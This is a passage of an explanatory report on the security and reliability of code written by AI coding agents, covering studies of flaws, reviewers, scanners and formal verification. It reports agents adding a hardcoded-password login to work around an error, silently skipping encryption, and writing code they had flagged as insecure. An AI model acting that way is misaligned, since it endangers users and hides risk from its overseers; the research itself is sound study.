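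Objective defects, where the agent puts working code ahead of security, account for 274 flaws (23.1%). One application kept the keys to users' accounts in the browser, "encrypted" with base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. In the code, the agent described this as suitable for a demo. In another case, when a login service kept returning an error, the agent added a second way to log in, with a username and password written into the code.

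The other 752 flaws (63.4%) come from what the researchers call knowledge defects. In most of these, the code broke a security rule that the user had never mentioned. For example, one program wrote text from an outside service straight into a web page, which would let an attacker run code in visitors' browsers.

In one of the stranger knowledge defects, a user told an agent to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each character along the alphabet, and then to publish the result, and the agent did both. In another, an agent called an encryption function that doesn't exist, much as models invent packages, and the surrounding code suppressed the error and continued without encrypting anything.

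### What better instructions changed

Deng and colleagues then tested whether a different prompt or set-up would have prevented the flaws. They took 70 of them, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and had an agent build the same feature again, three times with each of eight set-ups, for 210 runs per set-up. The standard set-up was GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, with a short prompt of the kind a non-expert might write, and the other seven each changed one thing.

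| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Standard | 25.7% |
| Prompt also asks for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent also has a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Prompt also asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Prompt also asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
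| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |

Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate, although the request didn't mention security. Among flaws that came from unstated rules, the rate fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. The agent must have known many of these rules already, so "knowledge defect" is a misleading name for the problem. In 90 of the 434 runs where a flaw came back, the agent mentioned the risk and wrote the insecure code anyway.

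These results are more encouraging than those from SusVibes, where naming the type of flaw hardly helped. But Deng and colleagues checked each run only for the return of the original flaw or a similar one, so a set-up that prevented that flaw could still have introduced others.

The detailed prompts did worst. After reading the agents' logs, the researchers attributed this to the agents following the technical instructions literally and using less of their own judgement. If they are right, a user who copies technical details without understanding them may get less secure code than one who simply describes what they want.

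In 22% of the combinations of flaw and set-up, the three runs did not all give the same result, so the same request could produce a secure feature one time and an insecure one the next.

### Weaknesses and warnings in open-source projects

Deng and colleagues selected applications that agents had written almost entirely. Most generated code is in projects that also contain human-written code, and researchers usually use automatic scanners to look for defects in those projects.

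Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, searched for files whose comments or project descriptions credited an AI tool. They found 733, nearly all from Copilot and mostly written in 2022 and 2023. They ran two scanners on each file and checked the warnings by hand. At least one security weakness appeared in 27.3% of the files, and the weaknesses fell into 43 types in the CWE catalogue.

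The most common weakness, at 18% of the total, was the use of random numbers that an attacker could predict. This is dangerous in a password generator but harmless in most games, and 16% of the Python files came from games. Many of the projects were also small and had few users. The study therefore shows that people published Copilot's code with weaknesses in it, but gives little evidence of how much harm followed.

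(Fu and colleagues also tried having Copilot's chat assistant repair a sample of the code. It removed 19.3% of the weaknesses with its standard repair command and 55.5% when they gave it the scanners' warnings.)

According to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 files credited to AI tools and found a weakness in 12.1% of them, much lower than the 27.3% found by Fu and colleagues. The rate depends heavily on which files and scanners researchers choose, so neither figure applies to generated code in general.

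### How long the problems last

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) checked whether problems introduced in 302,579 commits signed by five AI tools were later fixed. The commits came from 6,299 fairly popular projects. The researchers scanned the code just before and just after each commit, and counted a problem as new if it appeared on a line the commit had changed. They then looked for the same problem in the project's latest version.

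About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of the 484,366 problems, 89% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Another 6% were likely bugs, and 5% were security issues. All 28,931 likely bugs came from about 0.5% of the commits.

The same tools removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

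The latest versions of the projects still contained 22.7% of the problems that the researchers could track. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. This suggests that developers remove most problems soon or not at all, although the older commits may come from different kinds of projects. The figures are also approximate, because in a sample the researchers checked by hand, about one problem in seven was a false alarm, and the method had misjudged whether about as many had been fixed.

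Liu and colleagues didn't compare these commits with human ones, because developers may use AI without leaving a trace and no reliable set of purely human commits exists. They cite earlier research in which code smells in human-written projects also lasted a long time. The 22.7% could therefore be better or worse than the figure for human-written code.

### Before and after adopting Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that added a settings file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with a matched group of 1,380 similar projects that did not. Most of the 806 projects added the file between August 2024 and March 2025.

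Their method compares the change in warnings in projects that adopted Cursor with the change in similar projects over the same months. Suppose a project goes from 100 warnings to 160 after adopting Cursor, while similar projects go from 100 to 120. The method attributes 40 of the 60 added warnings to Cursor. This removes the effects of fixed differences between projects and of trends that affect them all. The estimate is still wrong if something else that affects warnings changed in the Cursor projects at the same time, such as a decision to rebuild the program.

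Developers added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. The decline in quality lasted. On average, scanner warnings rose by 30% and complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, by 42%. (The paper's discussion puts the rise in complexity at 25%, which doesn't match its results table.)

The extra warnings seem to come mainly from the extra code. When He and colleagues accounted for each project's growth in a second statistical model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher. Cursor users may therefore have produced about as many warnings per line as other developers, in code that was somewhat harder to understand. The total number of warnings still matters to whoever maintains the program.

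He and colleagues also estimate that more complex code slows later work. But complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel the boost from Cursor, so they think many developers also became frustrated with the tool and used it less.

These estimates are uncertain because the settings file shows only that one person tried Cursor, and the average includes projects that soon gave it up. Warnings and complexity rose more in projects where the people who edited the Cursor settings also made at least 80% of the commits, which supports the view that Cursor caused the rise. The comparison projects probably also contained generated code, since many developers already used Copilot or ChatGPT. The study therefore measures the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, rather than the difference between using AI and using none.

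### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology run Vibe Security Radar, a public tracker that counts the vulnerabilities in public registers that they can trace to an AI tool. According to the tracker, their software finds the commit that fixed a flaw, traces the faulty lines back to the commit that introduced them, and checks that commit for an AI tool's signature. They then use a language model to assess whether that commit caused the flaw.

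Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* gives 74 confirmed cases as of April 2026, of which 14 were critical and 25 high. The team found about 18 cases in 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026. The monthly counts were 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March, the latest month covered, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. (The online list, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, shows 78 cases up to 24 March, so the total depends slightly on the version.)

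Several of the listed flaws are in OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and control through chat apps. In one, code signed by Claude Code was supposed to accept messages only from people on an approved list. If the owner turned the list on but left it empty, the program accepted messages from everybody. A test with an empty list would have exposed the mistake.

The count is certainly too low. The team could trace only flaws for which it found a fix, and only 24% of the 46,831 notices it scanned came with one. The count also misses every case where somebody removed the AI signature. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the real number is probably 5 to 10 times higher, which would be about 370 to 740 cases. Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, which seems to be largely vibe-coded.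 It has more than 300 security notices, but only around 20 show clear signs of AI. Zhao's estimate is an informed guess, and OpenClaw may not be typical in how many signatures are missing.

The sharp rise in early 2026 doesn't show that generated code became less secure, because agents were writing more code, which alone would raise the count. The count would also rise if more tools signed their commits or more people searched for flaws. Georgia Tech notes that Claude Code and Copilot account for most cases partly because they leave the clearest signatures, so the list can't be used to rank the tools either.

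### The Lovable database flaw

The best-documented incident involves a class of websites generated with Lovable. These sites often kept their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases, and each visitor's browser sent requests directly to the database. The requests require a key that anyone can read, as Supabase intends. Protecting the data therefore depends on row-level security, a set of rules in the database about which rows each visitor may read or change.

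Many of the generated sites had no such rules, or had faulty ones. These sites still worked normally because their pages requested only the data they needed. But a visitor could edit the request to retrieve every row in the table.

On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer, an employee of Lovable's competitor Replit, discovered that a site called Linkable, which turned LinkedIn profiles into websites, was exposing the email addresses of about 500 users (Palmer, 2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*). Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script to check the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. They found exposed data in 170 of them (10.3%), including names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services. They checked only the home pages, so the true number was probably higher.

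In April an engineer at Palantir independently found the same flaw and extracted people's home addresses and how much they owed. Lovable added a security scan ten days later, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a site had any rules, not whether they were right. In late May, Palmer could still add a record marked as paid to Linkable's database without paying. A Lovable employee maintained that site, so the mistake wasn't limited to customers who knew nothing about security.

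Palmer had a commercial reason to publicise a rival's flaw, but the Palantir engineer's discovery supports the account. The flaw is now registered as CVE-2025-48757, and Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-48757* (2025). The documented harm is limited to exposure of the data, because the people Palmer describes as having read it were engineers who reported the problem. Others could have copied the data without anyone noticing.

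Lovable disputes the entry, and NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the official American record, gives the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. That may be valid as a contract term, but it is a poor safeguard. Many customers use Lovable because they can't program, and those who have never heard of row-level security won't check it.

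### Smaller faults that reached users

Liu and colleagues trace some mistakes from the commit that introduced them to the one that fixed them. In one case, the coding agent Devin changed a function in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages. The new code passed on an undefined variable, `cache`, so every call to the function failed with an error. Calling the function once before release or running an ordinary code scanner would have revealed the mistake. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

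The second case is in Data Formulator, Microsoft's tool for exploring data. Copilot wrote a feature for refreshing data that inserted a table name supplied by the user directly into an SQL command, a flaw like the one in the unsubscribe function described earlier. The feature worked, and the code stayed in the project for several weeks before the maintainer replaced it. Liu and colleagues describe a possible attack but don't report that anyone carried it out.

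### Outages

Outages at large companies are harder to trace to generated code, because outsiders usually can't see the code. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages caused by AI code. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't show that generated code is less reliable than human-written code. Suppose models write half of a company's code, their half is as reliable as the rest, and faulty code causes three outages. The chance that generated code caused at least one is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%.

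The reaction to a series of failures in November 2026 shows how readily people blame AI. Within a few days, Microsoft's email service went down, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for over four hours, and several other large organisations had outages. Allen (2026), in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, blames the outages on companies that replaced experienced developers with generated code.

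The explanations given for particular outages do not involve machine-generated code. *Why is Everything Breaking?* (Hanna and Muldowney) reports that officials eventually blamed the flight stoppage on newly installed fibre-optic cable. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, reports that Microsoft traced its outage to a faulty repair from July that made servers lock up under certain loads, and said that AI agents were not involved. Woodruff believes this, and attributes the failures to people who wrote, reviewed and tested code in the old way.

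AI did contribute to some of the outages indirectly. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that companies were hurrying to repair security flaws that AI had found in existing software, and that some of the repairs caused system failures. Rushed repairs can fail whether a person or an AI writes them.

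## Whether other checks can replace a human who understands the code

The last premise in the argument for concern is that no other safeguard makes up for weak tests, careless acceptance and poor understanding. If automatic checks removed 95% of the remaining defects, one in twenty would be left, even if nobody understood the code.

The strongest case against the concern starts from the point that software needs checking, but not necessarily by a person. A customer's card details are just as safe if a program finds the flaw that would have exposed them. Programmers already leave many checks to tools that have no theory of the program in Naur's sense, such as the part of a compiler that rejects an attempt to add a number to a name.

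In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that human review is now redundant for most changes. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and a study at Microsoft concluded that it rarely catches deep logic errors. Agents produce more code than people can read, so reviewers approve changes because they look right and pass the tests. Monperrus proposes having independent agents review agents' code and reserving human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

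The point about rubber-stamping fits the evidence, since Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous requests. But the weakness of human review doesn't show that AI review works well, and any check proposed as a replacement needs its own evidence. Monperrus reports no new experiment and relies partly on scores from SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can write fixes rather than find other people's mistakes.

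### Asking the model for better code

The easiest safeguard is to tell the model to write secure code, but the results vary a lot. Naming the type of flaw barely helped in SusVibes, while asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate at which the flaws that Deng and colleagues studied came back. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) gave five models 50 requests for security-sensitive code. Telling the models to follow good security practice lowered the share of flawed programs from 64.8% to 60.8% and hardly changed the rate of memory errors.

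Researchers have proposed more elaborate techniques, in which a model plans first, criticises its own draft, looks up examples or divides the work among several agents. The 29 security methods that Kadam tested on Gemma 4 31B were part of a comparison of 66 techniques. The other 37 aimed at faster or more readable code. Of the 66, 51 did better than a single attempt by the model on the quality they were meant to improve.

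However, many of these techniques call the model several times, and several plain attempts are also more likely to succeed than one. Suppose a model gets a task right half the time, and a technique that calls it four times raises this to 70%. With four independent plain attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If an automatic ranking picks out a right one in four-fifths of those cases, the user gets a correct program 75% of the time, which is better than the technique's 70% for the same number of calls.

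Kadam compared the techniques with a baseline that generated about four answers and kept the one that automatic scanners scored best. Of the 66 comparisons, the technique was clearly better in one and clearly worse in 22, and the other 43 were too close to call. Luck alone would be expected to produce about two clear wins. Some techniques used more or fewer than four calls to the model, but the totals changed little when the baseline was given about as many calls as each family of techniques used.

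The comparison used one mid-sized model and mostly short programs, so a technique might still be worth using on a large project. The baseline also has a weakness. In a related experiment with two Gemma models, drawing more answers produced code with fewer scanner warnings, but that code passed fewer of HumanEval's stronger tests because the ranking favoured tidy code over correct code.

*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compared extra training on secure examples with three kinds of prompt on five models, and found the training by far the most effective. All four methods could remove SQL injection completely, but they did worse on checking users' input, and some repairs added new weaknesses. The researchers counted weaknesses with CodeQL, an automatic scanner, though, and Kadam found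 that extra training clearly beat the baseline only on such scanners' counts.

### Scanners, and models that review themselves

Scanners are good at finding mistakes for which somebody has written a rule. Blain and Noiseux show how much can lie outside the rules. Their main example is a line of C that models often write:

```
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The line reserves memory for *n* whole numbers of 4 bytes each. If the computer multiplies in 32 bits, the largest result it can hold is 4,294,967,295. For *n* = 1,073,741,825, the correct result is 4,294,967,300, which is too large, so the computed result wraps around to 4. The program then reserves room for one number but writes more than a billion, overwriting whatever comes next in memory.

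Blain and Noiseux's tool, COBALT, searches for such lines and passes the arithmetic to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a formula true. If Z3 finds an *n* for which the multiplication wraps round, that value proves the flaw. COBALT proved 90 flaws this way in 250 programs. Six common scanners, including CodeQL, together flagged only two of the 90, and only because the code also used a function well known to be unsafe.

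The 97.8% covers only flaws that COBALT had already proved, so it does not measure the share of all flaws that scanners miss, and no scanner could have beaten COBALT on this test. Blain and Noiseux, who ran the test, founded the company behind COBALT. A proof shows that some value breaks the arithmetic, but not that an attacker can supply that value. Most current computers do this multiplication in 64 bits, where the *n* above causes no overflow. Blain and Noiseux did get a crash or a working attack from six of the seven findings they tried to exploit. The scanner test still shows that a clean scan is no evidence about types of flaw that the scanner has no working rule for.

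They then gave 89 of the proven flaws back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 (78.7%). As with the invented package names, a model can often recognise a mistake it has just made. Models tend to leave out the overflow check because much public C code lacks it, but text that follows a request for a security review is likely to describe flaws. Missing knowledge therefore doesn't explain most of these flaws, and a second pass by the same model may remove some that a warning in the first prompt doesn't prevent.

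But all 89 programs were flawed, so a reviewer that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. One model, Mistral Large, scored 17 out of 17, and the experiment can't show whether it recognized the flaws or tends to call code vulnerable regardless.

Most code has no serious flaw, so false alarms can easily outnumber correct warnings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, and an automated reviewer flags 80% of those and 20% of the sound ones. It raises 40 correct warnings and 190 false ones, so only about one warning in six is correct. Someone who understands the code can tell which ones are correct, but a vibe coder has to either ignore them all or let the agent change 190 functions that were fine.

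### How many faults AI reviewers catch

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test of AI reviewers. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were added to the program, and people found the other half afterwards. The AI reviewers could explore the project but were not told that the change contained a bug.

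The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its five most important comments in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed and that were found only after the change was merged into the program. This is the more telling result for Monperrus's case. Opus 5 also caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found, and missed about a fifth of them. Reviewers had found half of all the bugs and the agent caught 64.2% of the other half, so together they would have caught 82.1%.

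That total assumes people review just as well with an agent's comments in front of them. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers given AI reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

The agents' bug detection fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large private codebases. Fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, and more required knowledge of the project to detect. Some of the open-source bugs and their repairs may also have been in the models' training data, while the private code certainly was not. The agents also did worse on large changes, and some relied on a misleading description of what a change did.

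Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many were wrong, so their test gives no false-alarm rate.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured both the share of known defects that AI reviewers found and the usefulness of their comments, using 174 changes and older models. The best reviewers found about a third of the defects. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, although other language models rated 78% of its comments useful. A team could therefore be satisfied with the comments without noticing that the tool missed nearly all of the bugs. The gap between one third and 71.9% probably reflects both the older models and the simpler set-up, in which most reviewers saw only the change itself.

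### When a review makes the code worse

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on false alarms, because the reviewing models had to return a finished program. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solved 116 programming problems, and each then reviewed its own solutions and the other's. The reviewer could keep a solution or rewrite it, but could not run it.

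| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Claude's review of GPT-5.5's programs helped a great deal, while GPT-5.5's review of Claude's programs did more harm than good.

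Let *p* be the share of programs that are correct before review, *f* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer fixes, and *b* the share of correct ones that it breaks. Review helps only if

(1 − *p*) × *f* > *p* × *b*

which is the same as *p* < *f* / (*f* + *b*). With Claude's figures as a reviewer of GPT-5.5 (*f* = 0.79, *b* = 0.06), review helps as long as fewer than 93% of the programs are already correct. With GPT-5.5's figures as a reviewer of Claude (*f* = 0.30, *b* = 0.12), the limit is about 71%, and 91% of Claude's programs were correct to begin with. Ten wrong programs are too few to fix that limit precisely, but the direction is clear. As writers improve, a reviewer that breaks the same share of good code eventually does net harm.

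AI reviewers that can run the code should break less of it, because they can test an objection before acting on it. Giving them more elaborate instructions may not help. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that such instructions can make a model more likely to criticise correct code and to defend wrong verdicts with persuasive explanations.

### Errors that the writer and the reviewer share

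An agent's reviewer is often another copy of the same model. If both find the same things hard, the reviewer will miss flaws just where the writer makes them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts a formula from research on the reliability of human-written software. For a task *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the writer makes a mistake and *t*(*x*) the chance that the reviewer then misses it. Averaged over tasks, the chance that a mistake gets through is

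E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The first term is the product of the two average rates. The second, the covariance, is positive when both rates tend to be high on the same tasks.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 2% chance of a mistake and a 10% chance that the reviewer misses it, and half are hard, with chances of 18% and 70%. Then 6.4% of all tasks end with an undetected mistake, which is (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.18 × 0.70) / 2. Multiplying the average chances, 10% and 40%, would give only 4%.

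Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, measured how often programs written by different coding agents fail on the same inputs. They had agents from several companies write the same missile-defence program in three languages, using the specification from a 1986 experiment with human programmers. They then ran the 48 programs that passed a first screening on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with an expected 115 if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

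The 27 human-written programs of 1986 also failed on the same inputs, so shared mistakes are not unique to models. Running several programs and taking the majority answer still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

There is less evidence about reviewers. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude. Together, a fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The study was small, and Song excluded some records because their origin was doubtful. It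 also used planted errors rather than the model's own mistakes, which a second copy of the model should be most likely to miss.

Ghanem points out that using another company's model to review the code may not help much, since competing models are trained on much of the same public code. A scanner or a mathematical proof works differently, so it won't necessarily miss the same faults as a model, at least among the types of fault it covers.

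### Attackers can use the same tools

Attackers and defenders can both use models to find flaws. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that this limits the assurance any AI review can give. Serious flaws often appear only under long and unusual chains of conditions, and a defender with a fixed search budget will leave many of those chains unexplored. If the search finds nothing, an attacker with a stronger model, more computing power or a better idea of where to look may still find a flaw. Next year's models may also find flaws in code that passes today's best review.

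Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can search for flaws before release, usually with the source code, and one repair protects every user. In a 2025 contest held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automatic systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws with no human help, and 18 unknown ones in real open-source code, according to Ghanem. But a defender has to keep searching as attackers' models improve, and nobody is likely to do that for a shop's booking page that an agent wrote in an afternoon and the owner hasn't touched since.

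### Proof

Tests and reviews examine some of a program's behaviour, while formal verification covers every possible input. It requires an exact specification of what the program should do, a proof that the program meets the specification on every possible input, and software that checks each step of the proof.

Take a function that sorts a list of numbers. Somebody might specify it as follows: for any two positions in the result, the number in the earlier one is no larger than the number in the later one. That sounds right, but this function meets the specification:

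```
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that the numbers in the result be in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof takes one line, and the checker rightly accepts it. The specification lacks a requirement that the result contain the same elements as the original list.

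Even that is easy to get wrong. If the specification requires only that every number in one list also appear in the other, a function could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] and still meet it. Requiring the same length as well still allows [1, 1, 3]. The specification has to state that each number appears as many times in the result as in the original, so that any function that meets it does sort.

Proof checking is attractive for generated code because nobody has to trust the model that wrote the program or the proof. If a step in the proof is wrong, the checker rejects it, however plausible it looks. The checker can also be a small program that experts have examined for years, so blind spots shared by writer and reviewer matter much less.

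Until recently, models were poor at writing proofs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results from May 2026 on VeriContest, a benchmark of programming-competition problems with expert-reviewed specifications. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each task.

| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Write the program from the description | 92.18% |
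| Write the specification from the description | 48.31% |
| Prove that a given program meets a given specification | 13.95% |
| Do all three from the description | 5.29% |

By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had machine-checked proofs for all 1,007 problems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved the necessary 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours, at a typical cost of $1.20 each, and a cheaper model later proved most of them again. The agents could revise a proof after the checker rejected it, and they used a tool, made by the researchers' company, that translates programs into the proof language Lean. The tool doesn't explain all of the progress, because Opus 5.5 failed on only one of the 50 problems with the longest proofs when it tried them in the benchmark's original proof system.

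Models had improved earlier on easier proof tasks. In the DafnyBench benchmark, a model fills in missing hints so that a checker can complete a proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score on this benchmark rose from about 68% to about 89%.

These programs are short and come from competitions, and the people who built VeriContest had supplied both the code and the specifications. With proofs now cheap, the specification becomes the weak point. If a system wrote 92% of the programs correctly, proved every one of them and got the specification right 48% of the time, it would deliver the right program with the right guarantee for about 44% of tasks, assuming that success at one step is unrelated to success at another. (Newer models may well write better specifications than GPT-5.5 did in May.)

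Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, show how little the word "verified" can mean. They reran an existing method with Claude Opus 4.7, and the checker accepted 99.1% of its solutions to HumanEval's problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs stated nothing about what the result should be, so the checker had confirmed only such things as that the program would finish. Just 1.9% referred to a separate specification. (A program can also state its requirements directly in the code, so a missing reference doesn't by itself make a proof worthless.)

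In Vempaty and colleagues' own stricter system, every proof had to refer to a specification, but 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. They give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If its specification requires only that the result be zero or more, a function that always returns 0 meets it, even for the list [5, 3, 7].

Some weak specifications are easy to expose by checking them against wrong answers. If the first sorting specification accepts [] as the result of sorting [3, 1, 2], it is missing a requirement. But a person or a model has to think of the wrong answer and know that it is wrong.

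With formal verification, people therefore have to understand the specification instead of the program. For sorting, that is much less work, because the specification takes two sentences and a fast sorting program may take a hundred lines. The difference is much smaller for business rules such as a shop's discounts, which may take as long to specify as to program. A specification can also leave out whole kinds of behaviour. For example, a proof that a password check always gives the right answer would not reveal a timing flaw like the one in Django.

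Livshits doubts that vibe coders will read specifications. Astrogator, a system Livshits describes, restates the user's request in a simple formal language for the user to confirm. It verified 83% of correct programs and caught 92% of incorrect ones. When it couldn't verify a correct program, somebody still had to work out whether the code or the formal restatement was at fault.

### Who answers for the code

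Rules about generated contributions began as a response to the number of them. In December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned answers written with it. The moderators said the answers were often wrong but looked plausible, and were so easy to produce that volunteers couldn't check them all.

Open-source projects have since adopted different policies. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 because of concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, did the same in 2025, mainly because it was unclear whether contributors had the legal right to submit such code. These reasons would apply even if the contributor understood every line of the code.

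Other projects allow generated code but hold a person responsible for it. The Linux kernel's rules require a person to review the code and sign for it, and don't let an agent sign. In January 2026, LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, adopted a policy requiring contributors to read generated code before asking others to review it and to be able to answer questions about it. This policy comes closest to requiring that somebody understand the code.

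Three European Union laws hold companies responsible for their software, whoever or whatever wrote it, but don't require anyone to be able to explain the code. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell digital products to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. Most of the act's other duties, such as assessing security risks during design, start in December 2027. A new directive on product liability treats software as a product, so people harmed by it can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under data-protection law, even a shop that only uses generated software has had to keep customers' data reasonably secure since 2018.

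Someone can therefore be accountable for code without understanding it. A manager who signs for code that nobody has read gives injured customers someone to claim against, but signing doesn't directly remove any defects. It may reduce them indirectly, if the threat of a claim persuades the company to pay for better checks.

Ghanem accepts that machines can take over much of the checking, but wants people to decide what the software should do, be accountable for it, and be able to stop it. Monperrus expects developers to spend their time specifying requirements and directing agents, and would also keep people in charge of high-risk changes. Neither would require a person to read every line. They differ less from each other than from LLVM's maintainers, who want contributors to be able to explain every change, even a low-risk one.

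Monperrus's forecast that mandatory human review won't last seems plausible for routine changes in projects with strong tests, where AI reviewers such as Opus 5 already catch most of the bugs that people let through. It seems less plausible for large private codebases, where those reviewers did worst and much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. LLVM's rule is also hard to apply in practice, because a maintainer who asks a contributor why a change works often can't tell whether the reply comes from the contributor or the agent that wrote the code.
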